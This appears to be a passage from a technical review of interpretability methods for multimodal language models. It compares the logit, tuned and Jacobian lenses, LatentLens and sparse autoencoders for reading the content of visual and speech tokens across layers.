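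The corpus also limits what LatentLens can find. Krojer and colleagues expect less meaningful results for specialized scientific images and for cultural contexts that Visual Genome covers poorly. Nouns make up 45% to 50% of the matches, which may reflect how people describe regions of photographs more than the content of the visual tokens.

The match also depends on which phrases are in the collection. For 20 visual tokens, the researchers asked GPT-4o to rewrite the words before the match and kept the versions with the highest cosine similarity to the token. This improved the match for 17 tokens, though only by 0.017 on average. For seven of them, a lower-ranked word became the best match. In one case, "meats" in "the placard shows assorted meats" replaced "beef" in "the sign reads dried beef king".

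The phrases seem to add information when the match is good. Krojer and colleagues looked at 50 successful readings and judged that the preceding words helped in 64% of cases, made no difference in 28% and were misleading in 8%. Because the sample included only successes, it doesn't show how often a phrase makes a wrong match look convincing.

The most useful missing control is again to judge the same words against a different picture, where "building" and "background" might often pass too.

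### Trying the lenses on speech

Language models can also process speech through an adapter, which plays the same role as the projector for images. A recording is a useful test because its transcript shows which word belongs at each moment, whereas an image patch has no single correct description.

Ògúnrèmí, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Transcribe, Translate, or Transliterate*, applied a form of the embedding lens to three speech models: SALMONN, Qwen2-Audio and Phi-4-Multimodal. For each adapter output $q$, they found the vocabulary item $i$ with the highest value of

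$$\cos(q - m,\ E_i - m)$$

where $E_i$ is the item's input embedding and $m$ is the average of all the embeddings. Subtracting $m$ removes a component that the word embeddings share.

The researchers then lined up the outputs with the spoken words and checked each word in a fixed order, stopping at the first success:

1. Transcription: one of the nearest items is the spoken word.
2. Translation: one of them is the word's translation.
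3. Related meaning: one of them has a similarity of at least 0.54 to the word in a separate set of multilingual word vectors.
4. Similar sound: the items contain at least half of the word's speech sounds, in the right order.

These checks accounted for up to half of the words, depending on the model and language. The nearest items were mostly English even when the speech was not. In a French sentence about someone who died in Osaka on Tuesday, the nearest item to "mort" was "die", and the nearest to "mardi" (Tuesday) was "Sunday". "Sunday" counts as a related meaning, although a listener would consider it a mistake.

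The nearest items in SALMONN and Qwen2-Audio were often translations and related words, while those in Phi-4-Multimodal were mostly word pieces that sounded like the spoken word. For the Italian "desiderio", Phi-4's nearest items included "desider", "ir" and "io". Ògúnrèmí and colleagues suggest that this difference depends on the speech encoder. SALMONN and Qwen2-Audio use Whisper, which was trained to translate speech into English as well as to transcribe it, while Phi-4's encoder was trained only to transcribe. This is plausible, but the three models also differ in their adapters, language models and training data.

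Linear probes found information that the nearest words did not show, identifying the spoken word from Qwen2-Audio's adapter outputs 69.7% of the time. In Phi-4-Multimodal, the nearest words mostly reflect sound, but the vectors also carry meaning. When the vectors were averaged over each sentence, their similarities had a correlation of 0.54 with human judgements of meaning after the adapter, up from 0.21 before it.

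*Interleaved Speech Language Models Latently Work In Text* (Sternberg, Maimon and Adi, 2026) tested LatentLens on speech, with a stricter standard for a correct word. Its models have no adapter. They convert speech into discrete units in the vocabulary and learn from sequences that switch between speech and text. For each written word, the paper averaged the word's internal vectors over many sentences to get one reference vector per layer. It counted a spoken word as found if that exact word appeared in the top ten at any of its positions and at any layer.

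| Model | Speech | Logit lens | LatentLens variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, one-third mixed sequences | Synthetic prompts | 61.9% | 68.1% |
| | Natural recordings | 71.7% | 40.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, two-thirds mixed sequences | Synthetic prompts | 49.0% | 71.9% |
| | Natural recordings | 57.7% | 51.7% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, one-third mixed sequences | Synthetic prompts | 32.9% | 58.7% |
| | Natural recordings | 40.8% | 43.6% |

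A word counts as a match if it appears at any position in any layer, so each word has many chances to match. As a control, Sternberg and colleagues applied the same rule to 20 other words of similar frequency for every spoken word. These control words appeared much less often, so the matches are not just common words that turn up everywhere.

LatentLens did better than the logit lens on all the synthetic prompts, but on natural recordings it did worse in two of the three models. This may be partly because the methods rank different sets of words. The logit lens always ranks the whole vocabulary, while the LatentLens variant ranks the test words and some random distractors, so a more varied set of recordings probably adds candidates.

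## Working out why early layers decode poorly

In the nine models that Krojer and colleagues trained, the logit lens found few fitting words for visual tokens in the early layers, while LatentLens found them for most tokens at the same layers. There are three main explanations for the logit lens's early failures:

1. The unembedding matrix only suits late layers, so it reads early text vectors badly too.
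2. Visual tokens start outside the set of features that the language model uses for text, and only take on those features late.
3. Visual tokens carry readable meaning from the start, but in the form that text takes in the middle layers.

A poor fit with the unembedding matrix could occur alongside either late alignment or a middle-layer form. But those two are competing explanations, because they differ on whether a visual token resembles text when it enters the language model.

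### Does text decode any better?

If the unembedding matrix causes the problem, early text vectors should decode about as badly as early visual tokens. Belrose and colleagues' poor results on several text-only models support this explanation. In many layers of BLOOM, for example, the top word was often just the input token.

These results aren't a fair baseline for images, though. Belrose and colleagues wanted the lens to match the model's final prediction, so returning the input token was a failure. For an image patch, the equivalent would be a success, because researchers want the content of the patch.

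A fair baseline would use the same language model, layers and scoring rule for text as for visual tokens. One could run captions through the model, apply the logit lens to each word, and accept either the word itself or a sensible next word. The input layer can be tested without captions, by passing every row of the embedding matrix through the final normalization and the unembedding matrix and counting how often the row's own word appears in the top five. This should work well in GPT-2, which uses the same matrix for input and output, but it may not in Llama models. Krojer and colleagues cite earlier work for the claim that the lens works best in late layers, but don't report a text baseline for their own models.

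The closest experiment is in *Process then Retrieve* (2026), which used PaliGemma 2 10B, a 42-layer vision-language model from Google. The paper copied vectors from earlier layers over those in the last few layers (38 to 41) and measured how an output logit changed. Copying early text vectors lowered the logit by 16.70, while copying early or middle visual vectors raised it by about 3.5.

The last layers of this network can't use early text vectors, which supports the idea that these vectors are in the wrong form for the unembedding matrix. However, overwriting late text vectors may also delete the answer the model has built up by then, which could also explain the failure. The result for visual tokens shows that late layers can still use them in their early form, but not that they decode to fitting words, since the model could be retrieving their content through attention.

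The unembedding matrix can't be the whole explanation. If it were, visual tokens should become readable near the output, as text tokens do. This happened in six of the nine models, but in the other three the success rate rose little even in late layers, perhaps because training applies no loss at the visual positions.

### Sparse autoencoders as a test for each layer

To test whether visual tokens share the features of text, researchers need a description of those features at every layer. Sparse autoencoders provide one. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites an internal vector $x$ as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. It has two steps, which Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*, write as

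$$f = \text{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The first step gives each feature a strength $f$. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so most features have a strength of zero. The second step multiplies each active feature's direction by its strength and adds the results to get a reconstruction $\hat{x}$. The dictionary typically has 10 to 100 times as many features as $x$ has entries.

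Training minimizes

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|f\|_1$$

The first term penalizes poor reconstruction, and the second penalizes activating many features or activating them strongly. As a result, many features represent something a person can name, such as dogs or the colour red. Researchers then have a language model write a short description of each feature, based on the text that activates it.

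An autoencoder trained on text can also test other vectors. If a visual token is made up of the same features as text at that layer, the autoencoder should reconstruct it accurately from a few of them. Otherwise, the autoencoder will probably use many features, leave a large error, or both.

Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues ran this test in *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs* (2025), on a model they built from CLIP and Gemma-2-2B, a small Google language model. They froze both networks and trained only a linear projector between them, using LLaVA-1.5's training data. Because the language model hadn't changed, they could use Gemma Scope, an existing set of autoencoders trained on its text vectors.

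They made three measurements at each layer:

- The reconstruction error for visual tokens, averaged over 5,000 examples.
- The share of the dictionary's features that were active, on the same examples.
- The share of 1,000 images for which a feature description matched the picture. They took the three most strongly activated features across all the image's tokens, after removing features that were active on many inputs, and asked GPT-4o whether any description strongly matched something in the image.

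For comparison, Venhoff and colleagues ran a text version of the relevant visual information through the language model. In the early layers, the visual tokens had high errors and activated many features, and the descriptions rarely matched. All three measures converged near layer 18 of 26. They conclude that visual tokens are misaligned with the language model's features before that point and gradually align with them. They also argue that the logit lens can't detect this process in the early layers.

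The description test is fairly lenient, since an image passes if just one of its tokens has one fitting feature. The test shows when some of the image's content becomes visible in the text features, but not how many tokens carry that content.

#### A different result in Llama

Kravets and colleagues repeated the measurements with three image encoders (CLIP, DINOv2 and I-JEPA) and three frozen language models. In Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, visual tokens also aligned late, in some cases only near the end of the network. In Llama-3.1-8B, they never aligned. Their errors stayed high, they activated many features at every depth, and few feature descriptions matched the images.

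The Llama model could still use its visual tokens. With CLIP as the encoder, it scored 996 on the perception part of MME, a general test of vision-language models, and 41.3 on GQA, a set of questions about photographs. Gemma-2-2B scored 994 and 43.0. So a visual token can be useful without passing the autoencoder test at any layer.

Gemma-2-9B, which is closer to Llama in size, scored 1198 and 49.6. Alignment may still help. When Kravets and colleagues added the autoencoder's error to the projector's training loss, the early mismatch disappeared in all three language models, and most of Llama's scores improved.

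### Does the error partly reflect vector length?

Both groups use the raw squared error, which depends on the length of the vector, and visual tokens in the early layers are often tens of times as long as text vectors. If a text vector has length 10 and the autoencoder misses 10% of its squared length, the error is 10. For a visual token 37 times as long, as in LLaVA-1.5, missing the same share gives an error of 13,690.

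Length can also increase the number of active features. Suppose a feature has an encoder direction of length 1 and turns on when its match with a vector exceeds 2. A text vector of length 10 with a cosine similarity of 0.1 to that direction gives a match of 1, so the feature stays off. A visual token of length 370 pointing the same way as the text vector gives a match of 37, so the feature turns on strongly. Long visual tokens could therefore look badly reconstructed and dense even if they pointed in the same directions as text.

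The convergence in later layers could have a similar cause. Text vectors start short and grow with depth, while long visual vectors change relatively little. As the two become closer in length, their errors should become closer too, even if what the visual tokens represent doesn't change.

This might also help explain the difference between Gemma and Llama. Some of the models that Krojer and colleagues built on Llama 3, a close relative of Llama 3.1, had extremely long visual token vectors. If the model built by Kravets and colleagues had them too, its text vectors might never grow long enough to match. LatentLens doesn't take length into account, and it found fitting words for 62% of visual tokens in Llama 3 with SigLIP and 77% with DINOv2.

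All of this is an inference from the formulas, and neither autoencoder study tests it. Length alone doesn't easily explain why the description matches improved at about the same depth as the errors, though it could affect the matches too. The three strongest features in an image are likely to come from its longest tokens, and in CLIP the longest tokens are sinks, which are almost the same for every image. Removing features that are active on many images should reduce this problem but may not eliminate it.

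A direct test would be to rescale each visual token's vector to the typical length of text token vectors at the same layer before passing it to the autoencoder, and then divide the error by the vector's squared length. If the early mismatch shrinks a lot, much of it was due to length, but if it remains, the visual tokens' directions differ from those of text.

One could also test whether the part that the autoencoder misses affects the model's output. *Line of Sight* (2025) replaced a model's visual tokens with their autoencoder reconstructions, and accuracy on questions about images fell only slightly. These autoencoders were trained on images as well as text, so the result doesn't show that text features are enough, but the same test would work with autoencoders trained only on text.

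When the researchers replaced the text tokens as well, accuracy dropped almost to chance. They suggest the multiple-choice questions were too different from the captions and simple instructions the autoencoders had trained on. A large error can therefore mean that the input is unfamiliar to the autoencoder, even if it is ordinary text.

### The Mid-Layer Leap

LatentLens can test the middle-layer explanation because its stored text vectors come from several layers. For each visual token, Krojer and colleagues recorded which layers supplied the five closest text vectors. They found that visual tokens at the input tended to match text from the middle layers, a pattern called the Mid-Layer Leap.

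In OLMo with SigLIP, most of the text neighbours of the input visual tokens came from layer 8. From about layer 8 onward, visual tokens were closest to text from their own layer. In Qwen2 with SigLIP, the closest text came from layer 16 regardless of the visual token's layer, and visual tokens in the Llama 3 models also tended to match text from a single layer throughout. Input visual tokens also matched text from a later layer in all six released models. In Qwen2-VL that was only layer 4, and visual tokens matched text from their own layer almost immediately afterwards.

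Krojer and colleagues attribute the leap to the processing an image goes through before it reaches the language model. A word enters the model as a row of the embedding table and picks up context over the first few layers. A visual token has already been through a deep image encoder, so it arrives with context and resembles a text token that has been through several layers.

The slow drift of visual tokens in frozen language models fits this explanation. Because the drift is slow, whatever form a token has at the input mostly survives until the middle layers. That doesn't show the form is already suitable, since large vectors turn slowly in any case. Qwen2-VL also begins with a leap, even though it reworks its visual tokens heavily and they drift far from their input.

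The leap explains why the logit lens fails on tokens that LatentLens can read. If an input token resembles text from layer 8, the unembedding matrix should decode it about as poorly as it decodes text at layer 8. The leap may also explain some of the failures in late layers. The logit lens improved little in three models (Llama 3 with SigLIP, Llama 3 with DINOv2 and Qwen2 with SigLIP), and the visual tokens in all three kept matching one layer. Those tokens may never have reached a form that the unembedding matrix can decode. Llama 3 with CLIP is an exception, because its visual tokens also kept matching one layer but the logit lens did improve.

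The exact layers are less certain than the leap. The collection holds text vectors from only eight layers, so a visual token that most resembles layer 12 would have to match layer 8 or 16 instead. Cosine similarities may also not be comparable between layers. If all the text vectors in one layer share a large component that overlaps with visual tokens, that layer will supply many neighbours regardless of the image. Krojer and colleagues found no systematic evidence that a few extreme dimensions dominated the similarities, but a shared component can be spread over many dimensions. Subtracting each layer's average vector before searching would help test for one.

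#### Readable at the input first

Krojer and colleagues also retrained the projector for OLMo with CLIP and applied LatentLens at four points during training:

| Training steps | Interpretable tokens, layers 0 and 1 | Interpretable tokens, layers 2 to 31 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.3% | 11.3% |
| 1,000 | 67.0% | 17.0% |
| 6,000 | 75.4% | 75.0% |
| 12,000 | 71.0% | 71.4% |

After 1,000 steps, or about 8% of training, most visual tokens were readable at the input but few were readable deeper in the model. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that visual tokens become text-like only in later layers. At this stage, the language model's processing seems to have made them less readable.

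The low figure for deeper layers is surprising, because visual tokens barely change over the early layers of the finished model. After 1,000 training steps, they must have changed a great deal over those layers, or they would have stayed readable. The projector's output vectors may still have been short at that point, so each layer could change their direction more, and may have grown longer as training continued. Measuring their lengths at each checkpoint would test this.

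### Can visual tokens skip the early layers?

If visual tokens arrive in a middle-layer form, the early layers should add little to them. Fan and colleagues tested this by retraining LLaVA-1.5-7B so that visual tokens entered at a later layer. In two other versions, visual tokens entered at the usual place, but the researchers disabled either their attention updates or their feed-forward updates. Text tokens could still read the visual tokens in every version.

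| Version | General questions | Reading text | Locating objects | Resisting hallucination | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.7 | 36.9 | 54.0 | 61.1 | 52.7 |
| Entry at layer 4 | 58.7 | 36.6 | 56.4 | 61.2 | 53.2 |
| Entry at layer 5 | 58.4 | 36.7 | 56.8 | 61.1 | 53.3 |
| Entry at layer 6 | 58.0 | 36.6 | 56.0 | 61.1 | 52.9 |
| Entry at layer 8 | 57.9 | 35.9 | 52.7 | 61.1 | 51.9 |
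| Entry at layer 10 | 57.0 | 36.0 | 52.0 | 60.1 | 51.3 |
| No attention updates | 58.7 | 35.4 | 37.2 | 62.0 | 48.3 |
| No feed-forward updates | 57.8 | 35.4 | 50.6 | 61.7 | 51.4 |

When visual tokens entered at layer 4, 5 or 6, scores on most tasks changed little, and scores for locating objects rose by two to three points. Scores declined when the tokens entered at layer 8 or later, but at layer 10 the average was only 1.4 points below the original.

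Disabling updates mainly affected the object location score, which fell from 54.0 to 37.2 without attention and to 50.6 without the feed-forward network. The paper's appendix swaps these two rows, but the discussion there and in the main text supports the order given here. Attention probably matters more for this task because describing a position often requires comparing patches.

These results show that a model can learn to manage without early visual processing, but not that the original LLaVA-1.5 makes no use of it, because retraining could let the projector and later layers compensate. Fan and colleagues used the embedding lens to check whether the projector had compensated by making visual tokens more like input words. They found that it hadn't, since about the same share of visual tokens matched their object's label on entry, whether the tokens entered at the input or as late as layer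 10. The embedding lens compares visual tokens only with input words, so this result doesn't show whether they had become more like middle-layer text.

### Making images from text vectors

The logit lens, the autoencoders and LatentLens all start with an image and look for text. *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (Wybitul, Rando and colleagues, 2026) instead starts with the vector for a word such as "Jupiter" at a given layer and searches for an image whose visual tokens have a similar vector at the same layer. If the resulting image looks like Jupiter, the text and image representations must share some content.

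They subtracted the average vector of 100 other words from each word's vector to remove what all words have in common. For the image, they subtracted the average visual token of a plain grey picture and then took a weighted average over the patches. Starting from grey, they adjusted the image over 600 steps to raise the cosine similarity between the word and image vectors. They used random shifts and noise to discourage patterns that would work only on this model. They then asked GPT-5 what the image showed.

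They tested over 100 concepts in Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers. At layer 1, GPT-5 recognized more than half of the animals, about 70% of the seasons, half of the activities and 30% of the celebrations. It failed to recognize famous people and nationalities at almost every layer.

GPT-5 had a hint in these tests, because the question named the category. There are only four seasons, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. Without the hint, GPT-5 reliably recognized only animals, so the animal results are the best evidence. Some of the images also contained the written name of the concept. These images still show a link between image and word, but the link may be to the word's spelling rather than to the concept's appearance. Wybitul and colleagues didn't count how often this happened.

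Recognition fell sharply at layers 15 and 20 and recovered only partly after that. It did not fall this way in InternVL 3 8B, which the researchers tested only on animals. They regard their results as a lower bound, since a failed search doesn't prove that no matching image exists.

An artificial image might match a word's vector even if ordinary photographs don't. In a smaller experiment that addresses this, Wybitul and colleagues compared the vectors for "apple" and "orange" with 100 photographs of each fruit. In the early layers of Gemma 3, each word was closer to photographs of its own fruit than to those of the other. This pattern did not hold in the middle layers, where both words were closer to random noise than to any of the photographs.

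### Late alignment or a middle-layer form?

Venhoff and colleagues seem to disagree with Krojer and colleagues about early visual tokens, but the two groups compared the tokens with text from different layers. Each autoencoder had learned from text at one layer, so the test at layer 1 measures whether a visual token resembles layer-1 text. LatentLens compares the token with text from eight layers. A visual token that resembles text from layer 10 would fail the autoencoder test at layer 1 and pass it once it reached layer 10. The middle-layer explanation therefore also predicts high errors in the early layers.

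The depths don't match exactly. Layer 18 of 26 is about 70% of the way through Gemma-2-2B, while the leap in OLMo and Llama 3 goes to layers between a quarter and halfway through. Differences between the models, gaps in the LatentLens collection, and the effect of length on autoencoder errors could each explain part of the mismatch.

The Gemma 3 results don't fit neatly with either explanation, because images and text already match at layer 1. This early match has two likely reasons. Gemma 3's language model was trained on images, so its early layers may have adapted to them, whereas Venhoff and colleagues kept their language model frozen. Wybitul and colleagues also subtracted the average image vector and the average word vector and ignored vector length, so a constant offset between the two sets couldn't hide a match.

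Such an offset could make visual tokens look unlike text long after their content is readable. *The Hidden Evolution of Disguised Visual Context inside the VLM* (2026) found that visual tokens already had rich semantic structure in the early layers, but that the image and text regions merged only in the final ones. The researchers saw this by reducing the vectors to three dimensions, which mainly shows the overall position of each group.

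The best evidence that later layers improve visual tokens comes from an experiment in which *Same Task, Different Circuits* (2025) took visual tokens from late layers and put them back into earlier ones. Accuracy on visual tasks rose by 4.6 points on average, which closed about 32% of the gap with the same tasks in text form. Visual tokens could still be readable at the input, because a readable token may lack information that later layers add.

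The evidence favours the middle-layer explanation for why early visual tokens are readable with LatentLens but not with the logit lens. The case for late alignment is weaker because it relies on same-layer comparisons and on errors that vary with length, and it didn't hold in Llama. But the crucial comparison, applying an autoencoder from a middle layer to visual tokens at the input, is still missing. The table lists this and three other observations that would help distinguish between the explanations.

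| Observation | The unembedding matrix only suits late layers | Visual tokens align late | Visual tokens start in a middle-layer form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens on text at the same early layers, with the same scoring | About as poor as for visual tokens | Better than for visual tokens | Poor for text from the layers that visual tokens resemble |
| LatentLens on input tokens, after subtracting each layer's average | No clear prediction | Few fitting words from any layer | Fitting words, mostly from middle layers |
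| Middle-layer text autoencoder on input tokens, rescaled to the length of text | No clear prediction | High error | Low error |
| Visual tokens inserted at a middle layer without retraining | No clear prediction | Much worse answers | Similar answers |

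## Training a translator for visual tokens

If visual tokens enter the language model in the form that text takes in its middle layers, they need translation before the unembedding matrix can map them to words. Some researchers fit a translator to a finished model and leave the model unchanged. Others change how the model trains so that its visual tokens decode to words directly. Researchers can use a fitted translator to study models already in use, as long as it doesn't add meaning of its own. Retraining a model shows that decodable visual tokens are possible, but not that ordinary models have them.

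### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues designed the tuned lens to improve on the logit lens's poor readings of text. It corrects each vector before decoding it:

$$\text{TunedLens}(h_\ell) = \text{Norm}[\,h_\ell + A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell\,]\,W_U$$

Each layer has its own matrix $A_\ell$ and vector $b_\ell$. The matrix starts at zero, so the tuned lens starts out as a logit lens. Training then reduces the KL divergence between the model's final word probabilities $p$ at a position and the probabilities $q_\ell$ that the lens gives there:

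$$\text{KL}(p \,\|\, q_\ell) = \sum_{v} p(v)\,\log\frac{p(v)}{q_\ell(v)}$$

The divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. The method needs no labels because the model's own output is the target.

Krojer and colleagues tested the tuned lens on visual tokens in four of their models, the three with the lowest logit lens scores and the one with the highest. They trained one map per layer on about 1.15 million visual tokens from 2,000 images. The table shows the share of visual tokens that GPT-5 judged interpretable, averaged over layers.

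| Model | Logit lens | Tuned lens | LatentLens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 with SigLIP | 7.1% | 8.9% | 62.3% |
| Llama 3 with DINOv2 | 7.2% | 6.4% | 77.4% |
| Qwen2 with SigLIP | 10.8% | 7.4% | 74.3% |
| OLMo with CLIP | 34.3% | 25.2% | 72.3% |

The tuned lens did slightly better than the logit lens in one model and worse in the other three. In OLMo with CLIP, it improved the readings in early layers but lowered the rate by 31 to 44 points at layers 24 to 31. If three of the nine sampled layers fall in that range, the other six must have gained only about 2 to 8 points on average.

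The likely cause is the training target, the model's final probabilities, although the experiment doesn't test this. Ordinary training makes these probabilities a prediction of the next word at text positions, but never compares them with anything at visual positions. The logit lens returns the same probabilities at the last layer, so a perfect tuned lens would give the last layer's reading at every layer. For example, if the logit lens returns "couch" for a patch at layer 24, but the model's final output for that patch is "potato", the tuned lens learns to return "potato" at layer 24 as well. If few of the final outputs fit the image, the lens has few useful targets to learn from.

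The maps may also have trained badly. Comparing the words they produce with the model's final outputs at the same positions would help distinguish the two explanations. If the words match the outputs, the problem is the target; otherwise, it is the training.

The Mid-Layer Leap suggests a different way to use the tuned lens. One could fit its maps on captions, where the final outputs were trained, and then apply the layer-8 map to input visual tokens that resemble layer-8 text. This would give the lens a better target, but the lens would probably still return next words in some cases, because that is what text positions predict.

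### The Jacobian lens

Another way to build a translator is to measure how a vector affects the output. Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced one such method, the Jacobian lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026).

Suppose we change the vector at one position in layer $\ell$ very slightly and let the rest of the model run. The final vectors at that position and all later positions shift a little in response. For small changes, the shift is a linear function of the change, and the Jacobian is the matrix that describes this function. Gurnee and colleagues average it over positions and over 1,000 prompts:

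$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

Here $t$ is the position of the change and $t'$ is the position of the effect. The lens then replaces all the remaining layers with this one matrix:

$$\text{JacobianLens}(h_\ell) = \text{Norm}[\,J_\ell h_\ell\,]\,W_U$$

A two-dimensional example shows why this can help. Suppose that $(1, 0)$ means "cat" and $(0, 1)$ means "car" at the output, and that the remaining layers swap the two coordinates. A vector $(0, 1)$ at layer $\ell$ will therefore end up as "cat", but the logit lens reads it as "car". The Jacobian records the swap:

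$$J_\ell = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_\ell \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The Jacobian lens gives the reading "cat". The logit lens is the special case in which $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged.

A vector's effect in one prompt depends on that prompt's task, so averaging over many prompts keeps the words that the vector tends to make more likely.

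Gurnee and colleagues used the Jacobian lens mainly on Anthropic's Claude models. In one example, they told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying an unrelated sentence. Midway through the copied sentence, the lens returned "nine" at some layers and "seven" at later ones. They found that the tuned lens tends to skip ahead to the model's output in such cases, because it is trained to match that output. Each Jacobian lens reading is limited to a single vocabulary item, and the readings were noisy in roughly the first third of the layers. They also found the logit lens quite useful in practice, though less reliable in earlier layers.

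#### Adapting it to images

The Jacobian lens avoids the tuned lens's main problem with visual tokens because it includes effects on later text positions, where the model's outputs are trained. But a plain average would also include effects on other visual positions, which usually far outnumber text positions.

Huang and Wang (2026), in *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, therefore count only effects on text positions. They estimate the Jacobian from images paired with questions and answers. For the language model, they average separately over changes at image positions, text positions and formatting tokens, and weight the three averages equally. They build a second lens for the image encoder by following the derivatives back through the projector.

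A visual token's vector after the last layer can't affect any text position, so its Jacobian at that point is exactly zero. Near the output, the averaged matrix that the lens applies to visual tokens must therefore come almost entirely from text and formatting positions.

Huang and Wang also found that the same words tended to come out on top for different images, with the name of the object far below them. They attribute this to a large component that all images share, like the offset $c$ described earlier, and remove it by subtracting the average vector $\mu_\ell$ of a set of ordinary photographs:

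$$\text{Norm}[\,J_\ell\,(h_\ell - \mu_\ell)\,]\,W_U$$

The choice of photographs matters. If half of them contain people, their average will partly represent people, and subtracting it will make "person" a little harder to find.

Huang and Wang followed these readings across checkpoints of a model they trained themselves. Concepts in the image became readable early in training, but the model became reliable at bringing out the concept a question was about only later. Measures based on the Jacobian lens tracked the growing match between images and words more clearly than the cosine similarity of the raw vectors did. We would expect this if a shared offset makes cosine similarity miss much of the match.

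#### Does it read more than the logit lens?

The best case for the Jacobian lens on image patches comes from *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*. The paper connects GLM-5.2, a text-only language model with 743 billion parameters, to an image encoder by training only a projector of about 50 million parameters. Its version of the lens averages the derivatives over 23 images.

In the two-word test on a dog standing on grass, the Jacobian lens read the dog's patches as "dog" from layer 12 of 78, while 70% to 90% of the grass patches stayed "grass". With the logit lens, "dog" began to outscore "grass" on the dog's patches only in the middle layers. In the control comparing "dog" with "cat", the Jacobian lens distinguished the two animals from the first layer. The logit lens was unreliable before about layer 50, and in pictures of cats it scored "dog" above "cat" even on the cat's patches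 until about layer 45. A heat map of the logit lens's "dog" scores from those layers would have shown a general bias toward the word.

At the input, the average visual token and the average text token had a cosine similarity of only 0.02. The early success of the Jacobian lens is further evidence that visual tokens can be readable even when they are far from text tokens.

But in smaller models (Qwen3 with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters), the Jacobian lens showed no comparable early signal, and the logit lens did better in late layers. The models differ in training as well as size, so the comparison doesn't show that size is responsible. The control was also small.

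The Jacobian lens showed no advantage over the logit lens in a small informal test on LLaVA-1.5-7B either. The test used 39 images and measured where an object's name ranked among the model's 32,000 vocabulary items at the visual positions. With the Jacobian lens, the median rank was 16 for objects in the picture, 111 for an absent object that the question named, and 430 for an absent object that it didn't. With the logit lens, the median rank was about 11 for objects in the picture and 282 or worse for absent ones, so it separated the two groups at least as well.

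In that test, the Jacobian lens beat a plain projection only inside CLIP, the image encoder, where the projection did no better than chance. The task was also much easier there, because the lens had to pick the right word from only 45, using an average over all patches and a correction for words that score high on every image. Still, a translator into the language model's vocabulary is more useful in CLIP, which has no unembedding matrix of its own.

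*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) reports that language and vision models agree approximately up to a rotation when compared through the Jacobian lens. This may be a reason to expect such translation to work, because a rotation is a linear map, the kind of correction these lenses can make.

#### Adding a question

A patch of a taxi could also be described as yellow or metallic, but a lens that returns one list of words tends to name the object. In *Decoder-as-a-Probe*, De Senneville, Bou and colleagues (2026) compute a separate Jacobian for each question, such as "Which word best describes the color of this object?"

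They run the question on images in which they know the object's outline. They then calculate how the vector that produces the answer changes with $\hat{v}$, the average of the object's input visual tokens. Averaging over images gives a matrix $J_\pi$ for question $\pi$. The score for a word $t$ with unembedding vector $U_t$ is

$$z_t = U_t \cdot J_\pi(\hat{v} - \hat{v}_0)$$

where $\hat{v}_0$ is the average of $\hat{v}$ over the images. The same formula works for a single patch.

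A full linear approximation would also include a constant term, the model's average answer vector. De Senneville and colleagues found that this term outweighed the evidence from the image. For example, it made "blue" about 33 times as probable as "red" before the lens used any image. Without the term, the lens sometimes returned "taxi" for a question about colour, or a correct answer in Chinese. They therefore leave the constant out of the scores but use it to choose the candidates, keeping the 200 words it ranks highest for an attribute or 5,000 for object names.

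The question and the list of candidates largely determine what kind of word comes out. A reading of "yellow" shows that yellow fits the token better than other colours do, but not that colour is the main thing the token represents.

### How much meaning can a translator add?

A visual token might contain information about pointed ears and whiskers but have no connection to the word "cat". A translator could learn to output "cat" for this combination. The reading would be correct, but the translator would have supplied the link between those features and the word. In a model of width 4,096, a single tuned lens matrix has nearly 17 million adjustable numbers, which is enough to learn many such links.

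Comparing Decoder-as-a-Probe with an ordinary linear probe gives an example with real data. The task was to pick an object's name from four options. The linear probe, trained on 16 labelled examples, was right 86.8% of the time, compared with 82.3% for the model's own answers. Decoder-as-a-Probe scored 78.7%, slightly below the model it approximates. The linear probe must have used information that the model had but didn't use for its answer, or combined information in a way that the model doesn't.

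The Jacobian lens is less likely to introduce a false connection, because it has no training target and every number in its matrix comes from the model's derivatives. However, those derivatives include the effects of all the later layers. If later layers tend to turn pointed ears into "cat", the lens will produce "cat" for a token that so far contains only the ears.

This weakens one conclusion from the GLM-5.2 experiment. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* argues that concepts are already formed when they leave the projector, and that the language model only translates them into its vocabulary. The early readings show that a fixed linear map can find a difference between dogs and cats in the tokens. A separate linear probe on the projector's output also distinguished objects from their background with an AUC of 0.96, and no later layer improved on this by more than 0.03. But neither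 result shows whether the tokens already contain the concept of a dog or only the visual features from which later layers infer it.

One way to check a translator is to test it on words that played no part in fitting it. A translator that has only memorized links between visual patterns and particular words should fail. De Senneville and colleagues ran this test with the 16-example version of their method:

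| What the question asks for | Number of concepts | Embedding lens | Decoder-as-a-Probe | Model's own answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 27 | 25.5% | 51.2% | 72.1% |
| Material | 10 | 39.4% | 65.8% | 77.4% |
| Shape | 17 | 24.3% | 53.9% | 63.4% |
| Activity | 21 | 24.5% | 42.3% | 64.6% |
| Object name | 1,313 | 10.6% | 24.3% | 28.5% |

The method was roughly twice as accurate as the embedding lens on most rows. Its training included no examples of these concepts, so its success must come from directions that different words share in the model. For object names, its accuracy was within about four points of the model's own. The gaps were larger for colour and activity, which suggests that a single linear map misses more of what the model does when it answers those questions.

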